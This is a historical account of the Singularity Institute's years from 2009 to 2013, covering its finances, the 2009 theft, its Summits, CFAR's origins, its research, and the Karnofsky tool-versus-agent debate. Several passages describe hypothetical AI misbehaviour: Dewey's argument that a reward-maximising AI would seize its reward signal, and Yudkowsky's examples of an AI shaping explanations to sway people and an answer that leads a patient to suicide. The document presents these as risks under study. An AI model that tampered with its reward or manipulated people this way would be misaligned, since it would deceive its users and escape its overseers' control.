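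The plan was also strategic. Nobody could yet test the institute's claims about superintelligence, but people could judge whether it had sorted out nutrition, and success there would show that some people are better at making sense of evidence. LessWrong readers who saw the notes were doubtful, and asked what diet had to do with AI and why the group would do better than the scientists who already write survey articles. Vassar needed outside money for the group, and it never started.

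He pursued a related idea in business instead. Luke Muehlhauser said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* in December 2011 that Vassar was launching a personalised-medicine company. Vassar had proposed giving up his salary several months earlier, but he kept the title of president and still promoted the institute wherever he went. He left in 2012, according to Timelines. The company, MetaMed, researched the medical literature for individual patients and closed in 2015.

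### The theft of 2009

In Vassar's first year as president, the institute had its worst financial loss to that point. Amy Willey Labenz, who began an internship in September 2009, discovered in November that someone had been stealing from the institute. The loss was $118,803, about 22 percent of the institute's $541,080 budget. The institute hired her as chief compliance officer in December and promoted her to chief operating officer the following April.

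The institute shared an accountant with two other charities. A person who had worked with its fellows recalled that the staff informally relied on the accountant to notice such things, but the accountant gave no warning.

Vassar emailed supporters in December 2009 to say that the institute had trusted someone who took advantage of that trust, and that the legal case limited what he could say. He invited further questions. It is unclear whether the email went to everyone on the newsletter list or only to donors. The Form 990 for 2009 gave the amount and a one-sentence explanation: "Misappropriation of assets, by a contractor, was discovered in November 2009." Some LessWrong readers learned of the theft only in 2011, when they began going through the tax returns.

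Accounts differ on who was responsible. The tax return attributes the theft to one contractor, and a commenter familiar with the case wrote in 2011 that only one contractor had the necessary access to the accounts. Timelines repeats the return's version in one entry but attributes the theft to two former employees in another. A police report from December 2009 listed a conspiracy charge, which is consistent with a second person's involvement but doesn't prove it. The report put the loss at only $51,000, so the institute probably discovered the rest later. The tax return is the better evidence because an officer signs it under penalty of perjury, but it doesn't rule out an accomplice.

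The institute pressed criminal charges instead of suing, partly to deter others from trying the same thing. In the spring of 2011, the case was still open and most of the money was missing.

Yudkowsky later explained that the directors had discussed reporting the theft and expected donors to punish them. They reported it anyway because they did not want a secret that somebody could expose, and because they thought they owed their donors honesty. Yudkowsky had also read that a typical embezzler passes through many charities before one accepts the embarrassment and goes to the police. Muehlhauser said he knew of another charity that had lost more and told nobody.

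Some readers of *SIAI*, the donor's study of the tax returns, thought the theft was evidence of poor judgement at the institute as well as poor bookkeeping. One commenter argued that people who teach a general method of clear thinking should be able to protect themselves from one of the most common risks an organisation faces. The criticism is fair, because the institute's appeal to donors depended on its staff being unusually good at foreseeing trouble, and they had failed to foresee an ordinary theft.

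### Thiel, Tallinn and the budget

The institute survived the loss because its income was growing. It took in $631,794 in 2009. In early 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that they were spending about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. Thiel had given $250,000 of that, which was between a third and a half of the total and twice his gift in 2007.

Four salaries and the fellows programme made up roughly four fifths of the budget. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Vassar $60,000, Willey Labenz $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000, while the fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month. The reserves would not have lasted a year if donations had stopped.

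A second rich backer was therefore important. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had co-founded Skype, spent several days in the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal of the institute's arguments. He found no one and became a donor. From 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011, he and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched gifts to the institute up to $125,000, so the drive could raise up to $250,000.

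Tallinn's search is not strong evidence that the institute was right, because a few days of conversation may not turn up the best objections. Karnofsky had his own doubts about the institute but thought that talking to Tallinn might change his mind. When Karnofsky asked what the institute would do with substantially more money, the staff said they had no immediate plans for it, though they expected that a project to build Friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year.

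### The later Summits and DeepMind

Under Vassar the Summit alternated between New York and San Francisco.

| Date | City | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 October 2009 | New York | The philosopher David Chalmers, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, Stephen Wolfram, Robin Hanson, Thiel |
| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, the magician and sceptic James Randi, Irene Pepperberg, who studied language in parrots |
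| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | Thiel, Tallinn, David Ferrucci of IBM, and Ken Jennings, the quiz champion whom Ferrucci's Watson program had beaten |
| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco | The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker, Temple Grandin, Peter Norvig, Vernor Vinge |

The institute's subject, nearly absent from the programme in 2008, returned in 2009. Yudkowsky spoke that year on cognitive biases and giant risks, and Salamon argued that research on the intelligence explosion was worth far more than it cost. Chalmers developed his talk into a long journal article that carefully examined the institute's central argument for an audience of academic philosophers. In 2011 Yudkowsky spoke about open problems in Friendly AI.

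Much of the rest had little to do with the singularity. A reviewer for The New Atlantis, a magazine often critical of transhumanism, complained that many speakers in 2009 had reused old talks and added a few remarks about the singularity at either end. The reviewer admired some of the talks, including Michael Nielsen's on quantum computing.

Attendance is hard to establish. *SIAI* reports that the 2009 Summit was bigger than the one before, and gives a secondhand claim that 2010 was the biggest yet. Since the free Summit of 2006 drew more than 1,800 people, that claim may refer only to paying crowds. The finances are clearer. The Summit's cost rose every year, but ticket sales and sponsorship kept up, and in 2010 it made a small surplus for the first time. The Summit therefore gave the institute publicity at almost no cost, but did not pay for its research.

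The 2010 Summit also helped DeepMind, the London company that later built AlphaGo Zero, raise money. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy with a doctorate in neuroscience, was founding it with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI, an aim few investors took seriously. Hassabis has told interviewers that he and Legg hoped to reach Thiel through the Summit. They met Thiel at a party at his house, where Hassabis talked to him about chess instead of asking for money, and Thiel invited them back to make their pitch. Journalists have credited Yudkowsky with introducing them. Thiel's venture fund then invested about $2.25 million, and Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million.

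The often-repeated story is essentially right, although the meeting took place at a party and Thiel was not one of that year's speakers. The founders might have found money elsewhere, but the institute had helped to fund a company that planned to build AGI before anyone had a theory of friendliness. It had warned Goertzel against doing the same. Legg did, however, share the institute's concern about the risks.

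### The Visiting Fellows

The institute looked for researchers mainly through the Visiting Fellows program, which grew out of the summer internships it began in 2008. From 2009, students and recent graduates came for a few months at a time to live together, study and write. Salamon managed the program at first, and Murray did later.

Recruitment was informal. Muehlhauser, then living in Los Angeles, had assumed he wasn't special enough even for an unpaid place, but Louie Helm, a volunteer, called him on Skype and talked him into applying. Muehlhauser was running the institute nine months after he first contacted it.

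By early 2011 most fellows received only a bed and food. Murray and two researchers, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, also received $1,500 a month. Murray told Karnofsky that the program had almost paid for itself through donations. The fellows were then trying to formalise Wei Dai's updateless decision theory and to model what friendliness would require. They were also studying the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations, for clues to humanity's chances of settling the stars.

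The institute listed several conference papers from 2009 as the work of its fellows. Carl Shulman wrote about arms control before an intelligence explosion and, with co-authors, about which moral theory a machine should follow. Rayhawk, Salamon and three others argued that forecasters should replace stories about AI with probability distributions over many uncertain quantities, as The Uncertain Future did. But the list mixed visitors with permanent staff and included Summit talks by Yudkowsky and Goertzel.

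De Blanc, a visiting fellow, wrote the most mathematical paper, "Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal Artificial Intelligence". It concerns an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. The agent has a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and it tries to make the average of that number as high as possible. That average may not exist. For example, if the agent gives its nth hypothesis a probability of 1/2ⁿ and the payoff under that hypothesis is 3ⁿ, each hypothesis adds (3/2)ⁿ to the average, and the total grows without limit. De Blanc showed that, under certain assumptions, if the agent's utility function has no upper or lower limit, every plan has an undefined value, so the agent has no way to choose between plans. Capping the utility function avoids the problem but requires someone to choose the cap.

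People who knew the program later disagreed about what it was for. One wrote in 2012 that most of its purpose was to introduce newcomers to the institute's ideas and sort them into useful roles, including the existing managers' jobs. Another replied that he had never heard of this aim and suspected that his colleague was attributing it to the program in hindsight. He recalled that fellows earned points for conference papers, votes on LessWrong, cleaning the house and giving people lifts, but not for improving the organisation. When he offered to help run the institute, someone told him that he was "too competent" and should start another business.

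If he remembered it correctly, the points system is better evidence of the institute's intentions than anyone's later memory of them. It suggests that the institute wanted writers and found managers by accident. Murray's description in 2011 was vaguer than either account. He said the program had "served a lot of different purposes" and had mostly been a way to bring in interesting people.

### From boot camp to CFAR

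The fellows program ended in its existing form in March 2011, and the institute turned to teaching. *Rationality Boot Camp*, which announced the program's replacement, invited applications for ten weeks of training that summer, with board, lodging and air fares paid. Six days a week, participants would get up, meditate, cook, attend lectures and exercise together. They would practise betting at the right odds, make requests that they knew people would refuse, and learn to draw in order to notice details they had been missing. Some would finish at Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert. The organisers promised to test their exercises on the participants and keep the ones that worked.

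Readers liked the idea but doubted the scale. One calculated that eleven hours a day for ten weeks came to 660 hours, asked how anyone would fill them, and recommended trying a single week first. Others disliked the military comparison and asked whether they could refuse an exercise.

The institute ran a one-week version in Berkeley from 28 May to 4 June, ending a few days before the long camp began. A participant's blog post, *The first four days* (2011), describes classes starting on 8 June. The writer warned that he had probably already edited his memories into a better story.

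The short camp was more successful than the ten-week one. In an anonymous survey at its end, participants gave an average of 9.3 out of 10 when asked whether they were glad they had come, and 6.9 when asked whether their thinking had improved. Yudkowsky conceded that the ten-week camp had gone less well and attributed this partly to its managers. A participant gave other reasons, saying that only people with a whole summer free could attend and that living in a crowded house becomes unpleasant after a few weeks. Another commenter pointed out that this explained why people enjoyed the long camp less, but not why they learned less from far more teaching, and he suspected that the institute was measuring enjoyment rather than learning.

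In 2012 the institute ran three more short camps, charging $650 for three days or $1,500 for eight. *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*, which advertised the camps, said the fees did not cover the costs because each camp took about five people more than a month to prepare. The curriculum combined probability and economics with body language and fashion sense. One popular class from 2011 taught people to estimate the value of information. If an untried route to work has an even chance of saving five minutes a day, it could save 20 hours over 240 working days. Trying it is therefore worth about 10 hours on average, and the most a person could lose is the extra time on one slow morning.

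The 2012 camps produced the first real test of the teaching. The organisers admitted 15 applicants at random and kept 17 others as a control group. They surveyed both groups before the camps and about a year later, and also asked their friends about them. Income, happiness and exercise did not visibly improve. But with groups this small, the trial had a good chance of detecting only a benefit of about one standard deviation or more, enough to lift an average person above 84 percent of the population. The result therefore counts against the "superpowers" that one graduate mentioned in the advertisement, but not against a modest benefit.

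The organisers had also interviewed applicants to measure how well they reasoned, the main skill the camps were meant to improve. They dropped this measure because its scores were unreliable. In its *2015 Longitudinal Study*, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which had taken over the camps, chose not to use a control group again, partly because of the expense.

CFAR began as part of the institute. In *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, Andrew Critch, a mathematician, names himself, Salamon, Julia Galef and Michael Smith as its founders. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* records that it was incorporated in 2011 as the Feynman Foundation. The staff called it "Rationality Org" until they announced its present name in May 2012. By July it had its own charitable status, and the institute planned to complete the separation later that year, according to a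 newsletter from MIRI (2012).

Muehlhauser gave a practical reason for the split. People at the institute regarded rationality training as preparation for work on AI, but many outsiders saw no connection between the two. With two organisations, donors could support either one, and the institute could concentrate on AI. Yudkowsky planned to return to AI full time once the new group was running.

In 2005 the institute's staff lived in Sunnyvale and Santa Clara, and by the end of 2009 it had an address on Adams Drive in Menlo Park. In February 2011 it was considering better living and working quarters. *SIAI* suggested moving to a cheaper part of the world, where its low-paid researchers could live better. The institute instead moved across the bay to Berkeley, where it held the first minicamp that May. By the summer of 2012 it was inviting interns to join it there. An article quoted in *The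 Happiness Code* (2016) reported that the institute and CFAR still shared an office in Berkeley.

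## Luke Muehlhauser's reforms, GiveWell's critique and the change of name, 2011 to 2013

Luke Muehlhauser joined the institute as an intern in April 2011. He had worked in IT and written a popular blog about atheism, but had no management experience. The institute made him a research fellow in September and executive director in November.

Muehlhauser took over an organisation that had no strategic plan or usable donor database and kept little record of what its projects cost. By May 2012 it had a plan and a full database, and he was publishing monthly progress reports and tracking the cost of each major project. Amy Willey Labenz had already tightened the financial controls after the theft of 2009. She consolidated the bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly.

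To solve a problem, Muehlhauser would read what experts said about it, ask people who had already solved it, and do what they advised. When he phoned the institute's official advisors, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He also recommended the book *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*.

Muehlhauser listed his reforms on LessWrong in May 2012, and Yudkowsky commented that they could not have happened without more money than the institute had had in earlier years. Muehlhauser disagreed publicly, writing that many of the changes had cost very little, and less than some of the institute's earlier spending, such as its funding of Goertzel's research. Yudkowsky then explained that he had never been able to run the institute and had known it. He said that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either, and that donations had kept it going until it could take a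 chance on Muehlhauser.

So the two men disagreed less than it first seemed. The institute had lacked competence, and money had given it time to become more competent. A reader with experience of other charities said that many take years to turn from a group of founders into a professional organisation. Another reader was more worried, and asked whether the institute, if it had ignored the standard advice on running a charity, might also be ignoring the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

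### Research in 2011 and 2012

Muehlhauser also wanted a short academic statement of the institute's case, since newcomers otherwise had to read Yudkowsky's long chapter or the Sequences. He and Anna Salamon wrote "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" for a collection that Springer published in 2012. They argued that there is a substantial chance that people will build human-level AI before 2100, and that much more capable AI would then probably follow through an intelligence explosion. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could bring enormous benefits.

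For the second claim, Muehlhauser and Salamon relied more on the ordinary advantages of software than on Yudkowsky's reactor analogy. Nerve fibres carry signals at most at about 75 metres a second, roughly four million times slower than light. A program can run on more or faster hardware, and programmers can edit it. It can also copy itself in minutes, whereas a human expert takes decades to train. If hardware is already plentiful when someone finds the right program, one AI could become millions almost at once, even if none improves its own design.

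They gave no date for human-level AI because forecasts of it have a poor record. In 2012, Kaj Sotala, who worked with the institute, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute collected 95 dated predictions and found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of amateurs.

One LessWrong reader told Muehlhauser that his papers seemed fluffy because they argued for obvious points, and said he had come to think of them as outreach. This was a fair description of the chapter, which made the case for working on Friendly AI but did not advance that work.

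The institute also had research associates, outside collaborators who mostly kept their own jobs. They included Peter de Blanc, Vladimir Nesov, Joshua Fox of IBM, and Daniel Dewey, a Google engineer whom the Future of Humanity Institute hired in 2012. In a 2011 paper, "Learning What to Value", Dewey argued that an AI built to maximise a reward signal would try to seize control of the signal. He proposed giving it several candidate utility functions and a probability for each. Suppose the AI gives function A a 70 percent chance of being right and function B a 30 percent chance. A plan that scores 10 under A and −100 under B averages 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23, while a plan that scores 6 and 5 averages 5.7, so the AI chooses the second. This makes the AI cautious when it is unsure what people want, but someone still has to decide which functions to include and what counts as evidence for each.

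### Löb's theorem and self-trust

In November 2012 Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász met for a week-long workshop on how a Friendly AI that rewrites itself could have reason to trust the new version. If the AI reasons by mathematical proof, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes that trust hard to justify.

One would like a formal system T, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, to prove its own soundness, in the sense of proving "if T proves P, then P is true" for every statement P. Löb showed that T can prove this only for statements that it can already prove. His argument uses a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then P".

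1. Suppose that T does prove "if T proves P, then P".
2. If T proves L, it can also prove that it has done so, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Combining this with L gives a proof of P.
3. T can follow step 2 itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves P". By the assumption in step 1, it also proves "if T proves L, then P".
4. But that is L, so T has proved L. By step 2, it can therefore prove P.

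An AI that acts only after proving in T that an action is safe might consider building a faster successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it could try to prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, such a general guarantee would let T prove that every action is safe, including the fatal ones. The AI could instead check each of the successor's actions itself, but then it would gain little from building one. It could also give the successor a weaker system that T can prove reliable, but each later successor would then need a still weaker system.

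The workshop tried replacing proof with probability. A system would assign a probability to every sentence, including sentences about its own probabilities, which it could determine to any desired precision but never exactly. This avoids the usual paradoxes. For example, one sentence might mean "the system gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the probability were clearly below one half, the system could determine that the sentence was true and would raise the probability to 1. If it were clearly above one half, the system could determine that the sentence was false and would lower the probability to 0. The probability is therefore exactly one half, but the system cannot determine whether it is slightly below.

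Muehlhauser credited the workshop with this "probabilistic metamathematics" in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), and said Christiano was still developing it. The four men proved that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, but did not show how to compute one. The work was real mathematics on a question few others were studying, though no AI of the time chose its actions by proving them safe.

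### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell doubted that work like the institute's would ever matter. After interviewing its staff in February 2011, he discussed his doubts with Jaan Tallinn in a phone call in May and in emails until late June. He compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone was using the internet. Tallinn, who put the chance of dying in an AI disaster at 10 percent or more, compared himself to a patient with a terminal disease, who cannot wait for the ideal moment to look for a cure. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call. He suspected that the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were too vague to apply to whatever actually happened. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the exchange.

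Karnofsky (2012) set out his objections on LessWrong in May 2012. GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute, and he thought that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating. Muehlhauser read a draft and conceded that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. Karnofsky counted this response in the institute's favour.

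Karnofsky first imagined that the institute had built a very powerful AI and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked a formal argument that its goals were Friendly. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent. The programmers might have chosen bad values, written good ones down incorrectly, or given the AI a faulty picture of the world. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where experts still find flaws in systems that have been proved secure. Above all, nobody would have tested the theory before everything depended on it.

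Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. He thought the hard part was choosing the right thing to prove, and that failure was certain without any proof. He also asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those experts would miss something. Human values are complicated, but the brain is finite, so there is a limit to what the experts would have to get right. This weakens Karnofsky's figure of 90 percent, for which he admitted he had no tight argument. But Yudkowsky also said he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had 200 years and no penalty for wrong guesses, and he believed it would have neither.

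Karnofsky also thought it more than 90 percent likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He argued that specialised AI might change the world, or the study of AI itself, so much that any earlier theory became useless. Friendliness might also come as part of competence, since programmers judged systems such as Apple's assistant Siri by whether they helped people.

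Muehlhauser replied in July that the case for the institute did not depend on a sudden jump. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks but would not necessarily do what people want, and that research could improve the odds of a good outcome. He said a Friendly AI team would study whichever designs looked likely, so new developments would change the team's direction without making its work useless. Karnofsky accepted that his criticisms had less force against such a broad mission. But he wrote that a broad mission is harder to judge by results, so donors need stronger evidence that the organisation pursuing it is exceptional.

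### Tool AI and agent AI

The argument that attracted the most attention used Google Maps as an example. The program scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can inspect it, ask for another or ignore it. Karnofsky called software of this kind a tool. A self-driving car might do the same calculation and then drive the route, which would make it an agent. Both programs work out which action would do best on some measure, but the tool presents that action to a person, while the agent carries it out.

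Karnofsky thought that a programmer who could separate the two steps could always replace "execute" with "display". He expected general AI to arrive as a tool because most existing software could run that way. He thought people could use such a tool to study Friendly AI and to test proposed goals before giving them to an agent. He saw no reason to expect it to deceive its users, because its display step would contain no instruction to maximise anything. He complained that the institute assumed a general AI would be an agent, and so encouraged people to build the more dangerous kind.

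Tallinn had already questioned in the 2011 emails how long a tool would remain a tool. He pointed out that a programmer could add a simple "master" program that repeatedly asked the tool what to do next and then did it. For example, the program might keep asking which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably be easy, but he worried more about a greedy or malicious owner, who would have no use for Friendliness theory.

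Tallinn also objected that Karnofsky's forecast required that the first general AI be a tool, that it have no harmful side effects, and that nobody use it to make another kind of AI. If each condition independently had a 90 percent chance, all three would hold only 73 percent of the time. Tallinn put the chance of the whole scenario below 10 percent and probably below 1 percent. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position, because he thought specialised AI would most likely make the institute's work obsolete first.

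In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) disputed that the two steps are simple. A powerful AI cannot score every possible plan, so it must search for good ones, and its search method affects which plans it finds. Computer scientists needed decades of mathematics and programming to show that 20 moves can solve any position of a Rubik's Cube. An AI that made discoveries of that sort would have to do research and write its own programs, which is very different from comparing routes on a map.

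Displaying the answer is also difficult. A chess computer's full reason for a move may be a tree of billions of positions. If the designers tell the AI to choose explanations that people will understand and accept, it starts to choose its words for their effect on people. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader in which an AI causes a death just by answering a question. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI replies that he will certainly die soon. The patient kills himself, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost.

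Yudkowsky added that much software already acts without human approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs buy shares within microseconds, because waiting for a person would take too long. Muehlhauser made a similar point about competition, arguing that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent.

Karnofsky answered with a more precise proposal based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A program would calculate AIXI's best plan, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would change the program until the plan looked safe, then carry it out by other means. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI maximises a quantity in its own sensory input and has no built-in concept of the outside world, so it is not obvious what the program would translate into readable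 form. He added that even listing a plan's effects requires information about what people care about. For example, a plan for rescuing someone's grandmother from a fire might destroy her music collection, and the AI would have to identify this as worth mentioning.

Karnofsky, unconvinced, replied that Google Maps does not think like a person either, yet its designers had used experiments to develop a display that people understand. Yudkowsky thought a route planner was too simple to show what would work for a mind, and the discussion ended without agreement. Yudkowsky had shown that a tool could be dangerous, but not that it would be as dangerous as an agent, and he acknowledged that there might be a difference.

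### Karnofsky's doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky also questioned whether the institute was fit for its work. He thought it had few impressive endorsements. Its supporters cited Thiel and Kurzweil, but he had heard both men speak and thought they disagreed with its central claims. It published little for the size of its staff, who spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training. The staff seemed to him to think themselves unusually rational, yet they had no outstanding achievements and avoided tests that might have proved them wrong. He thought a theft as large as the one in 2009 should not happen at such a small charity. He considered the new plan and monthly reports improvements, but they contained few measurable goals.

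Muehlhauser accepted much of this. He wrote that the institute had hardly tried to get endorsements, though the leading AI textbook discussed its ideas, and that it had concentrated on building a movement because it lacked the money and people for a serious research team. He admitted that the staff, including himself, had often overestimated their rationality, but said that rationality only weakly predicts success. Karnofsky thought that it strongly predicts success among people as privileged as the institute's supporters, so he still wanted to see achievements.

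Karnofsky had advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money into a fund for later grants instead of giving it to the Institute. Muehlhauser warned that the fund's administrators might ignore the donors' wishes, but withdrew the objection after looking into it. Both sides rejected a popular argument that even a tiny chance of saving the world would justify a donation, and Muehlhauser said that the chance was not tiny.

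### How Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell. That May, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he announced that the risks of advanced AI would be one of the organisation's major priorities.

Karnofsky explained his change of view in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that experts somewhere had good reasons for ignoring the institute, and had guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. Most had no considered objection and were either uninterested or afraid of looking foolish. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made arguments much like the institute's, and its good reception surprised Karnofsky.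 The AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky found the criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools.

Technical progress also made Karnofsky less confident in tool AI. He now thought that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, might produce a good agent more easily than a good tool. Deep learning made it very hard to see how a program reached its answer, but he did not give up on tools entirely. He also noted that the institute had improved its operations and become more focused, so his criticism had partly achieved its purpose.

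The later history of AI supports parts of both positions. ChatGPT could do little except answer the person typing when OpenAI released it in 2022. OpenAI had not written a utility function for it, and improved it by running it and correcting what went wrong, much as Karnofsky had expected. Programmers then connected such models to web browsers and other software and put them in a loop, in which the model proposed a step, another program carried it out, and the result went back to the model. By 2026 the leading models worked this way on long programming and research tasks.

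This is Tallinn's master program, and it was as easy to add as he had said. Karnofsky had told him that people would not connect a tool to the world until they were very confident that it was safe. People connected them much sooner, mainly because an assistant that finishes a job is worth more than one that describes how to do it. Yudkowsky was right about that incentive and about how hard it is to get an explanation that people can check. But these models were trained on huge amounts of text, and nobody has the kind of mathematical specification of their goals that he wanted to prove things about.

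### A new name

In December 2012 the institute sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had founded in 2008 to teach executives and students about fast-moving technologies. People often confused the two organisations, and the institute agreed to change its name as part of the deal. At the end of January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

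The old name had also caused confusion, because many people associated "singularity" with Kurzweil's forecasts, which the institute did not share, and academics could not tell from the word what its staff studied. The new name described the work that remained after CFAR took over the rationality training and Singularity University took over the conference. These changes let Muehlhauser put most of the institute's effort into mathematics. In April 2013 he brought a larger group of mathematicians and programmers to Berkeley for another workshop on Löb's theorem.
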